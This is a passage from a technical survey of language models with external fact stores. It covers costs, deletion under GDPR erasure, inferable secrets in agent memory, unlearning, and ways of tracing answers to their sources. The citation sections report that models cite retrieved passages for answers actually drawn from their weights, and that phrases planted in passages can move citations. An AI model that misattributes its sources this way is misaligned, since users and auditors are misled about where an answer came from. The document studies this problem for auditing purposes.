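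Training Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-weight model took 1.72 times as much computation as training its twin. Marking up the corpus took another 1.5 times the twin's training computation, bringing the total to 3.2 times, although other models can reuse the marked-up text. The model also took 2.2 times as long per token to write an answer. Co-LMLM, which doesn't write out its requests, avoids much of that delay.

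All of these models are tiny by commercial standards. A model with a trillion weights is nearly 2,800 times the size of the largest Co-LMLM. It is an open question whether masking would still work at that scale, and the rise in store-off scores with more text is discouraging.

### KARLA and models that already know the facts

Teaching a finished model to use a store would be much cheaper than training a new one. *KARLA* does this with open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The store is YAGO, a public knowledge base with 109 million facts. GPT-5 mini wrote 36,929 encyclopaedia-style paragraphs containing queries, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on these, masking the returned values.

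They then gave the models an empty store, in which every query fails. The scores are for PopQA, with ambiguous names cleared up beforehand:

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | Full store | Empty store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3 | 79.0 | 21.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.4 | 80.9 | 24.7 |
| 8 billion | 27.3 | 80.6 | 27.2 |

The smallest model did almost as well as the largest with a full store, but each model fell back to within 1.4 points of its starting score when the store was empty. The paper lists as an advantage that "all factual knowledge resides in the KB and not in the parameters", but these scores show that the old knowledge is still in the weights. Masking stops fine-tuning from adding the returned values to the weights, but nothing in the method removes what the models learned in pre-training. During training, the researchers replaced a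 tenth of the lookup results with a failure marker so that the models would learn to fall back on this knowledge when a lookup failed.

KARLA nevertheless usually follows the store when it conflicts with the weights. For 400 entities, the researchers replaced all the facts with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. The 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new value for 96.1% of questions without further training, compared with 87.3% for a Qwen3 model of the same size that had the altered records in its prompt. For the most famous quarter of the entities, whose original facts Qwen3 had presumably memorized best, KARLA scored 95.6% and Qwen3 scored 77.8%.

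This makes KARLA much more useful for correcting facts than for withholding them. If an operator changes the population of Paris in the store, users will usually get the new figure. If the operator deletes it, the lookup fails and the model may well supply the old figure from its weights. An auditor can at least see from the failure marker that such an answer came from the weights.

### Facts that never reached the store

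The scores above concern facts that developers tried to move out of the weights, or could have moved, but much of what a reader learns from a text is never turned into a record.

Zhao and colleagues extracted only facts that fit the form entity, relation, value. One of their training passages says that Joseph Avellone worked as CEO of a biomedical company called Veritas Medicine. The company's name is in a lookup, but the model still trains on the words "CEO of biomedical company", which are ordinary text, and on the lookup request, which contains the relation "CEO Of". The model can therefore still learn that Avellone ran a biomedical company, although the mask hides which one. Another passage puts the name of Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor in a lookup but leaves the subject of the thesis, the light of certain stars, as ordinary text.

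The same gaps appear in text the model generates. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model looked up his position, birthplace and birth date. It then wrote, without a lookup, that he had played baseball as a boy until an exhibition match changed his mind. When it looked up the year he joined his club, the store returned the club's name, and the model wrote "2013" anyway.

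KARLA is narrower still, because it uses 99 fixed relations from YAGO and needs more training to add another. Co-LMLM is broader, but Feldman and colleagues tested it mainly on Wikipedia-style facts. None of these systems moves explanations, procedures or general knowledge about how the world works out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues consider storing anything beyond facts about entities an open problem, partly because a freer format might lead the annotating model to hallucinate.

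Developers may also have little reason to move everything they can. Zhao and colleagues ranked facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict them, then trained versions with only the top 25, 50, 75 or 90% moved out of the weights. FactScore was 10.1 with no facts moved, 26.1 with half moved and 30.6 with all moved, so the first half brought 78% of the gain. A developer who cared only about accuracy and cost might reasonably move just that half and leave the common and easily inferred facts in the weights.

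## Experiments on deleting facts from the store

Disconnecting the whole store tests the weights, but operators rarely have a reason to do it. More often, someone asks them to remove one fact and keep everything else. Deleting the fact's record is enough only if the model cannot recover the fact from its weights or from other records in the store.

### The right to erasure

In Europe such a request can have legal force. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), obliges organisations to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when they no longer need it or the person has withdrawn consent. Exceptions include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims.

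The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, reviewed how 764 organisations handle erasure requests. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups, where many organisations wait for a newer copy to overwrite the data. If an operator restores an old backup of a knowledge store, the deleted records return unless someone has kept a list of past requests and reapplies them.

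Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, who act together as the DSK, published guidance on retrieval-augmented generation in 2025, titled *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*. The DSK notes that entries in a store are directly addressable, so an operator can delete one person's data from the documents and the vector database. But adding a store doesn't solve the problem of deleting data from the language model itself, and the DSK calls the exercise of data rights in such models "largely unsolved". It also warns that facts from the model's training can appear in answers that are supposed to rest on the documents alone.

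Deletion from the database itself seems reliable. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted 18 records from each of five vector databases, with three runs per database. In all 270 trials, the deleted record was missing from the top 40 results of a query that had previously ranked it first.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that deleted records leave a trace, but their evidence is weak. They found that removing the top result shifted the average position of the five results more than removing a record from outside the top five did. When a top result is removed, another record takes its place, so the average moves even if the deletion is perfect. Rebuilding the entire index didn't remove the effect either, which suggests that the record's absence causes it, rather than anything left behind.

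### Early removal tests

The Harry Potter demonstration also tested removal. SILO's developers measured perplexity on each of the seven novels with two stores of about a billion tokens of books, one containing the other six novels and one containing no Harry Potter. The average perplexity was 12.9 with the other novels and 16.5 without them, while the core with no store scored 17.4. Removing the six novels therefore eliminated 3.6 of the 4.5 points by which the store had lowered perplexity, or 80%.

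Neither store contained the test novel, so this experiment measures the effect of removing related books. It doesn't show what happens when an operator deletes a book and leaves its sequels in place, which is closer to a typical deletion request.

Zhao and colleagues tested deleting specific facts using a benchmark called TOFU, which consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The task is to make a model forget ten of these authors, or 5% of the material, and the result is compared with a "retain model" that never trained on those ten. Forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models' behaviour (a p-value above 0.05). A separate utility score measures how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

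To test forgetting, Zhao and colleagues taught Llama 3.2, an existing model with a billion weights, to use lookups. They then trained it on all 200 authors, with the returned values masked, and deleted the records for ten of those authors. The model passed the test and lost no utility.

This is a good result for masking, since the model had read about the ten authors during training and still behaved much like one that hadn't. But a p-value above 0.05 only means that the test didn't detect a difference, and it could easily miss a few surviving facts. TOFU is also an easy case for deletion, because the authors are fictional and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the store held every fact about them. Records about a real person are likely to overlap with records about their employer, relatives and home town.

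### Raeesi and Roed's deletion audit

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested what happens when such overlaps exist. They used the public 382-million-weight version of Zhao and colleagues' model and asked it about each fact under three conditions:

1. The store is intact and retrieval is on.
2. They have deleted the fact, but retrieval is still on.
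3. They have deleted the fact and turned retrieval off.

A correct answer in the third condition suggests that the fact is in the weights. If the model is right in the second condition but wrong in the third, something else in the store helped it answer.

The audit covered 2,038 facts, each with six styles of prompt, such as a direct question, a sentence to complete or a question preceded by worked examples, for a total of 12,228 deletions. The facts came from thirteen stores. One was released with the model, and Raeesi and Roed built the other twelve, with four versions for each of three subjects (countries, politicians and sports).

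When they deleted a fact, they also deleted its aliases, meaning records that state the same thing under other listed names. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 of the 12,228 cases, or 0.11%. With retrieval on, the result depended heavily on what else was in the store:

| Store | What it contains | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion, retrieval on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
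| Released | Facts extracted from Wikipedia | 46 | 0.7 |
| Base | Each fact once | 33 | 3.7 |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names only | 33 | 6.2 |
| Collision | Base plus similar records with different answers | 46 | 7.2 |
| Noise | Base plus reworded records with the same answer | 33 | 13.6 |

An answer can survive deletion if another record also contains it. In one example, the Noise store for countries contains both (United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C. and (Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C. The deletion procedure removes a record only if its subject, relation and value all match the target or its aliases. "Government of United States" isn't an alias of "United States", so deleting the first record leaves the second in the store.

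A user now asks for the capital, and the model requests (United States, Capital) as before. The software can't find that record, so it returns the nearest one left, which is the seat of government. The model copies "Washington, D.C." into its answer, and the user sees no sign of the deletion. In the Collision store, the nearest record is (United States, Largest City), so the model answers "New York City". The deleted fact stays hidden, but the user gets a false answer instead of a message that the system has no answer.

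The same thing could happen with personal data, which people may have a right to have erased. If a clinic deletes (Alice, Diagnosis) → diabetes but overlooks (Alice's treatment plan, Condition) → diabetes, a question about her diagnosis may well retrieve the second record, though the log would at least show the mismatch.

Even the Base stores, which hold each fact only once, gave the right answer 3.7% of the time after deletion. Raeesi and Roed don't explain this, but it may happen because different subjects share the same value. If someone deletes France's currency from a store of country facts, the nearest remaining record might be Germany's, which also contains "euro".

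### Two rates that agree by definition

Raeesi and Roed report two rates that match almost perfectly across stores and prompts. They call one "retrieval-mediated correctness" and the other the "retrieval artifact rate". Let ON be 1 if the model answers correctly after deletion with retrieval on, and 0 otherwise, and let OFF be the same with retrieval off. Let G be 1 if the retrieved candidates include a record equivalent to the deleted fact. For each fact, the two quantities are:

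$$R = ON \times (1 - OFF)$$

$$A = ON \times (1 - G)$$

R is the rate of answers that were right only with retrieval on, and A is the rate of right answers for which no equivalent record turned up. If the deletion removed every equivalent record, G is 0 and A equals ON. If the weights don't supply the answer, OFF is 0 and R equals ON. Raeesi and Roed prove that R and A are equal when both conditions hold.

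So the match confirms that the procedure deleted all the aliases it was meant to delete, but it isn't separate evidence that neighbouring records caused the surviving answers. The rates can differ only where the weights supply some answers, as happened with direct questions to the sports Noise store. There R was 4.4% and A was 5.6%, a difference of two facts out of 160, and the model got two facts right with retrieval off.

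### Limits of the audit

The model answered only 33 to 46% of questions correctly before any deletion, so most of the 12,228 deletions removed facts it couldn't have given anyway. As a share of the answers it originally got right, the 13.6% for the Noise stores becomes about 41%, and the 0.7% for the released store becomes about 1.5%.

Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In three of the twelve custom stores (Noise for politicians, and Base and Alias for sports), the model scored 0 to 1% even with every record in place. Those stores can't be used to test whether deletion works, but they lower the averages. The 13.6% average combines about 35% for countries, 4% for sports and a meaningless 0% for politicians. On direct questions about countries, deleting the record lowered a score for word overlap with the correct answer only from 63 to 47, about three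 quarters of its original value.

However, one setting in the audit probably made deletion look less effective than it would be in a stricter system. Zhao and colleagues' software returns "unknown" for any match below its similarity threshold, but Raeesi and Roed used a fallback that returns the nearest record anyway. Some of the surviving answers may therefore come from records that the threshold would have rejected. Raeesi and Roed didn't vary the threshold, so the size of this effect is unknown. The seat-of-government record might have passed the threshold anyway, because it is so close in meaning to the deleted one.

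The encouraging result for the released store, 4 correct answers in 600 attempts, comes from a small sample of 100 facts. Raeesi and Roed list an audit of the full store of 54.6 million records as future work, which suggests they used only part of it. A larger store would probably contain more rewordings of each fact, since the annotations contain millions of different wordings of relations.

Deleting facts from the store affected accuracy much more than the style of prompt did. After deletion, the share of correct answers ranged from 6.1% for fill-in-the-blank prompts to 9.9% for direct questions.

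### Why so little came from the weights

The 0.11% and the 38.5% that a model of the same size scored on T-REx with the store disconnected can both be right. They seem inconsistent, but the tests differ in at least three ways.

The most important difference is probably what the model reads just before it answers. With retrieval off in the audit, the model can still open a lookup, and the software returns "unknown". The model has learned to copy whatever a lookup returns, so it will often copy "unknown" or write something vague, even if the answer is in its weights. Raeesi and Roed didn't test this explanation, but they could by blocking the lookup markers so that the model has to finish the sentence without a lookup.

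The audit also scores answers more strictly than T-REx, requiring the whole answer to match instead of using the five-word rule. When Raeesi and Roed turned retrieval off and asked the model to continue a sentence about a country from the Base store, its output contained 18% of the words in the correct answers but no exact matches. Some of the deleted answers may have appeared inside longer phrases that the audit marked as wrong. For facts from the released store, the output contained only 1 to 5% of the words, so scoring can't explain the whole gap.

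Finally, guessing probably accounts for part of the T-REx score.

The audit is therefore good evidence that this system rarely reveals a deleted fact when its lookups fail in the normal way. This is what matters to an operator who controls the whole system and only lets users ask questions. It is much weaker evidence of what someone with a copy of the weights could extract, since that person could block the lookups or fine-tune the model to answer without them.

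### Secrets that other records imply

In Raeesi and Roed's stores, the surviving record explicitly contains the deleted answer. Deletion is harder when no single record contains the answer but it can be inferred from several together. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the long-term memory of AI agents, a knowledge store built from past conversations.

Suppose a manager tells an assistant that a supplier belongs to a colleague's husband, and later asks it to forget this. The assistant's memory also holds a contract naming the supplier, a company filing naming its owner, and a note about a dinner where the colleague introduced the owner as her husband. If only the original message is deleted, the assistant could still infer the fact from these three records. Deleting the dinner note as well would prevent this, unless another record, such as an invitation to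 the couple's wedding, also links the colleague to the owner.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let D be the records that state the secret, X the records the operator deletes, and T any minimal group of other records that together imply the secret. The system has forgotten it only if:

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap T \neq \varnothing \text{ for every } T$$

The operator must delete every record that states the secret and at least one record from each group that implies it. The example has two such groups, {contract, filing, dinner} and {contract, filing, invitation}. The filing is in both, so deleting it is enough to break up the two groups, and the operator doesn't have to delete everything related to the secret.

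The benchmark has 456 secrets hidden in conversations that average 2,893 turns (single messages). About 16 groups of messages imply each secret, but deleting at most five messages would leave every group incomplete. Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four language models. They measured how often the assistant could still answer a multiple-choice question about the secret through its own retrieval, and how often the same model could answer when given all the surviving evidence.

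Deleting only the messages that stated the secret left 85 to 99% of secrets recoverable from the remaining evidence. The system then searched for 20 related messages, and a language model chose ten more to delete. This still left 39 to 76% of secrets recoverable, even though ten deletions were more than enough to protect any one of them. The clean-up worked worst where the evidence linked different people or companies, because the system searched for text similar to the deletion request. If the request was about a colleague, for example, the search didn't find a company filing that never mentioned that colleague.

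Questioning the assistant is a poor way to check whether secrets have been deleted. In one design that stores and retrieves single messages, the assistant could answer about 10% of the questions after the clean-up, but the surviving evidence revealed 44% of the secrets. Someone with a better search tool or a better question could find many secrets that the assistant missed.

These percentages are not estimates for ordinary memories. Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations so that the evidence would reveal each secret independently, and most real secrets probably leave fewer clues. In their second measure, the model also receives exactly the right messages, which an outsider would first have to find.

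### Unlearning in the weights

Without a store, an operator who wants a model to forget something has to change its weights, which is called unlearning. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses training by raising the loss on the text to be forgotten. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, treats the unwanted answers as bad examples and trains the model away from them more stably than gradient ascent does.

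On TOFU, NPO lost some utility while it forgot the ten authors, and it damaged what the model knew about others. The remaining methods did worse, either failing to forget or losing much more of the model's general ability. Because one set of weights serves many facts, a change aimed at one of them affects its neighbours. Deleting a record has no such effect on the rest of the store, and it takes no training. (The comparison is not perfect, since some of the probability scores depend on how the answers are annotated, which differs between the two approaches.)

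Unlearning is also harder to verify than deletion from a store. Work cited by Raeesi and Roed, including a 2026 review by Lizzo and Heck, has generally found that traces of removed data are difficult to eliminate. A model may learn to avoid an answer without losing the information behind it, and later fine-tuning could then bring the answer back. The TOFU comparison scored the models only during and just after unlearning, so it doesn't show whether further training would have this effect. With a store, an operator can search for the deleted record and confirm that it is gone, though this helps only with facts that the weights never absorbed.

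### Wider deletion and canonical records

Raeesi and Roed propose two changes to the store but have tested neither. One is to delete every record within a certain similarity of the target as well as its aliases. That would probably remove the seat-of-government record, but it might also remove the record of the largest city in the United States, which the operator had no reason to delete.

*MemLeak* (2026) tested the deletion of facts from agents whose memory includes pictures. Following the links from deleted facts to other stored items reduced leakage from 48.7% to 12.0%. A model that examined the remaining pictures for clues then reduced it to 2.0%, but flagged 381 of 1,812 pictures (21%) for removal.

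Where the system looks for related records may matter more than how many it deletes. In a smaller experiment with 144 secrets, Zhang and colleagues found that deleting every candidate in the original set protected fewer secrets than deleting the same number of records chosen from a wider set.

Raeesi and Roed also propose keeping one canonical record per fact. When a new record arrives, the software checks whether the store already has the same fact in other words. If so, it saves a pointer to the existing record instead of a second copy. "Capital" and "Seat of Government" would then both lead to one entry, and deleting that entry would remove the fact under every name.

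This moves the hard part to when a record is added, because the software still has to recognise that two differently worded records state the same fact. It can also merge facts that should stay separate. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam but its government sits in The Hague, so treating "capital" and "seat of government" as the same relation would introduce an error. Canonical records would also help little with the secrets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, because the contract, the filing and the dinner note are different facts, each with a good reason to be in the store.

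## Experiments on tracing an answer to its source

Most records are never deleted, so an auditor usually has to determine whether an answer came from a record that is still in the store. The log shows that the model received the record, and the answer cites it, but the answer may still have come from elsewhere.

Tracing an answer to its source involves three separate facts: the system retrieved the record, the record supports the claim, and the record caused the model to make the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if all three are true. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The user can't tell from this text whether the model took the answer from the document, which would make the citation faithful,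 or answered from its weights and then attached a document that happened to agree. In the second case, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

The log shows whether the system retrieved a record, and anyone can read the record to check whether it supports the answer. It is harder to establish whether the record caused the answer, and a record can cause an answer it doesn't support. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and so writes a false claim that no passage supports.

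### Planted phrases

Wallat and colleagues ran the first test of post-rationalisation on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked the question again. A phrase with no factual context supports nothing, so a model that cites what it used should ignore it.

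Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues didn't measure how often the model would have cited these passages with nothing planted in them.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, included that control in a test of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

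The control matters more for some passages than for others:

- If the model had retrieved a passage but not cited it for the claim, removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. The model always gives the same answer to the same prompt here, so the control rate is zero and the planted words account for the whole effect.
- If the model had already cited the passage for another sentence, the control rate is 100% when any citation of it counts. A raw rate of 79 to 90% then looks alarming, but planting the words actually made citations of the passage less common. Counting only citations for the claim in question, the planted words moved 11 to 20% of them.
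- If the passage came from an unrelated question, the model and three others cited it without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

In the first of these set-ups, the citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, though the combined total, 145 out of 1,123, is closer to one in eight. Wallat and colleagues' 57% comes from the same kind of placement, so the missing control doesn't explain why it is so much higher. The different model and their decision to count only answers that repeated the phrase probably both contribute.

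These percentages don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the Ledger case, the original citation may well have been faithful. The test shows that a small change can move a citation, which makes citations weak evidence of where an answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the cartoon passage, since the planted words really are there. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

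Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited significantly more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on web text. The study could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 points. The result isn't surprising, since an agent gets its full reward for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong passage.

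### How one model decides to cite

Planted phrases test a model from the outside. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, using a method called activation patching. They ran the model twice on a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run the prompt included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it included an irrelevant sentence of similar structure. They then copied the network's internal values at one point from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the model towards opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence:

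$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}$$

If the preference for a bracket is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, which means that patching at that one point restores half of the effect.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the influential points. Replacing the internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation behaviour, even though the question is identical in both runs. The values there apparently encode that the country in the question also appears in the document. Later layers combine this with other signals. The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, although they should have been if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

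Van Dort and Heuss also changed the citations without changing most answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether answers were right. Weakening components by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

They conclude that the model can decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside answering. This would explain why planted names attract citations, but the evidence is incomplete. They didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes share. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests some overlap. The detailed analysis covers only one fairly small model reading one short document at a time.

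### Changing the retrieved fact

Both planting experiments leave the true fact in the prompt and watch the citation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, change the fact and watch the answer, a method called counterfactual value substitution. It is the test that separates a system that copies Napoleon's birthday from a record from one that ignores the record. One of their cases runs as follows:

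1. A user asks when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The model reads five retrieved passages and gives the date 1037, which also appears in the passages.
2. Software replaces 1037 with 1866 throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. The model answers the same question from the edited passages. If it now gives 1866, it used the passages. If it still gives 1037, the date came from its weights. If it gives neither, the case doesn't count.
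4. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire "began in 1037 when Tughril Beg founded it" and cited passages 1 and 2. No passage contained 1037 any more.

In another case, the software changed the year of the first iPhone's release, and the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The citation is still faithful, because the wrong date came from the cited text.

Abbas and colleagues asked each of six models 800 factual questions. The table shows how many claims kept the original value and how often the models cited a passage for each kind of claim.

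| Model | Claims that kept the original value | Share (%) | Of these, cited (%) | Claims from the passages, cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

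In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of the claims from the weights still had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation.

Larger Qwen models kept the original value more often, presumably because they had memorised more, though the differences between the three largest are within the margin of error. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B kept the original value almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

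### What the substitution rates mean

The rates depend heavily on how far the substitute is from the original. Abbas and colleagues normally moved a date by 18 to 40 years. When they moved it by only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The test counts a model as ignoring the passage even if it has read the passage and sensibly rejected an implausible date. The Seljuk case has this problem because the software recognised only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplied the rest by some factor, which moved the start of an eleventh-century empire to 1866. The smallest changes probably give the best estimate.

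Answers from the largest Qwen model often included doubts about the planted value. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model output the planted year, 2029, with a comment that the dates seemed unusually high. About a quarter of its records contained the planted value, an objection to it and the value learned in training. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

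The test may also undercount how often the weights contribute to an answer. When a model switches to the planted value, this shows that the passage can override the weights, but the weights could still have produced the original answer when the two agreed. Attributing such an answer to a single source may not make sense, just as it doesn't for a person who remembers a date and also sees it on the page.

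Small mistakes in the procedure can have large effects. An earlier version of the software changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage could contain the year 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also varied with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four for the same model.

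The largest model in the study has 14 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial models. The method also works only on answers that contain a value it can swap, which in practice is usually a date or another number. About 70% of the answers in the main question set contained such a value, but only 16.5% of longer explanations did. Nobody has measured how often a model takes an explanation or an opinion from its weights and cites a passage for it.

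An operator could still run the substitution test on a commercial model, because it only requires changing the retrieved text and generating a second answer. Doing this for every claim would be expensive, and the operator would have to know which value to change.

### Checks that don't change the facts

Abbas and colleagues therefore looked for a score that takes less compute and could still identify claims that came from the weights. They judged each score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from the weights gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Suppose two claims from the weights score 0.9 and 0.4, and three from the passages score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The claim from the weights scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing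 gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| Compare the whole sentence with and without passages | 0.70 |
| Compare the disputed token with and without passages | 0.79 |

#### Checking support

The usual way to verify a citation is to have another model judge whether the passage supports the claim. This check did no better than chance at detecting unfaithful citations. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from its weights picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check even though it is unfaithful.

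That explains well why the check fails in ordinary use, but it can't fully explain this experiment. After the substitution, none of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from its weights had a cited passage containing the claimed value. A competent checker should have detected this, but the one used here gave those claims higher support scores on average than it gave claims from the passages. Three other checkers did little better. A stronger checker might well do better on the edited passages, but it wouldn't help an auditor much, because real passages usually contain the right date.

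#### Removing passages

Another approach is to remove passages and see whether the answer becomes less likely. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does this efficiently. It removes random sets of sentences from the prompt, records the probability p that the model gives to its original answer each time, and fits a simple formula:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

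vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The fitted number wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed. A few sentences usually explain an answer, so the fitting method sets most of these numbers to zero. As a result, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences in one example.

Removing text to see whether the answer changes is useful for finding a sentence that the model misread or that an attacker inserted. It did poorly at distinguishing answers that came from the weights from those that came from the passages, with an AUROC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model on which Abbas and colleagues ran it. This is probably because facts are often available from more than one place. If three passages contain the date 1037, removing one hardly changes the answer, even if the model copied the date from it. If the weights also contain the date, removing all three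 passages may not change the answer much either. Substitution avoids this problem by making the model choose between two dates.

#### Comparing answers with and without the passages

The most successful scores used only the disputed token. They compared the model's probabilities at that point with and without the passages. If the model would have written 1037 anyway, the passages change these probabilities little and the claim looks suspicious. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens this signal by including words that nobody disputes.

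Even an AUROC of 0.79 overstates how well these scores identify where a claim came from, because they mainly measure what the model knew before it read anything. For 220 of its claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. After the substitution, it kept that value in 29 cases and followed the edited passage in the other 191. An auditor who attributed all 220 claims to the model's memory would therefore be wrong 87% of the time. Among these claims, the AUROC fell to 0.65.

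The auditor would also have to find the right token. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC for this model dropped from 0.76 to 0.67. On the main question set, no more than 45% of the claims flagged for any model came from the weights. If missing such a claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + c). When c is 3, that share is 25%, and flagging cut the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but still brought no benefit for three of the other models.

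Computing these scores requires the model's token probabilities with and without the passages. Developers of the leading closed models don't provide these probabilities, so an auditor of such a system can't compute the scores, even with a complete retrieval log.

### Matching answers to training text

If a model's training text is available, software can search it for the words of an answer. The case for an external store rests partly on the idea that nobody can trace what comes out of the weights, which is therefore too strong. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) runs such a search for the open OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of these, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, in 3.2 billion documents.

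The software builds an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. This lets it find the longest match for any part of an answer without reading the whole corpus. It keeps the matches with the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the question and answer. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens on one machine with no graphics processors, though the index needed 40 terabytes of fast storage.

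In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found training documents containing those exact words. An auditor couldn't find this match in a retrieval log. If the same fact appears in both a retrieved record and the training text, the weights are a possible source and a substitution test is worth running.

A match between an answer and a document doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as causes or citations. They measured relevance rather than causation, and the top document received an average relevance score of 1.82 from GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 3.

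Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 points behind another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that appear in many files. Finding no match is therefore poor evidence that a fact isn't in the weights.

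### Influence functions

Influence functions try to measure causation directly. They estimate how the loss on an answer q would change if the developer removed a training text z and trained the model again:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

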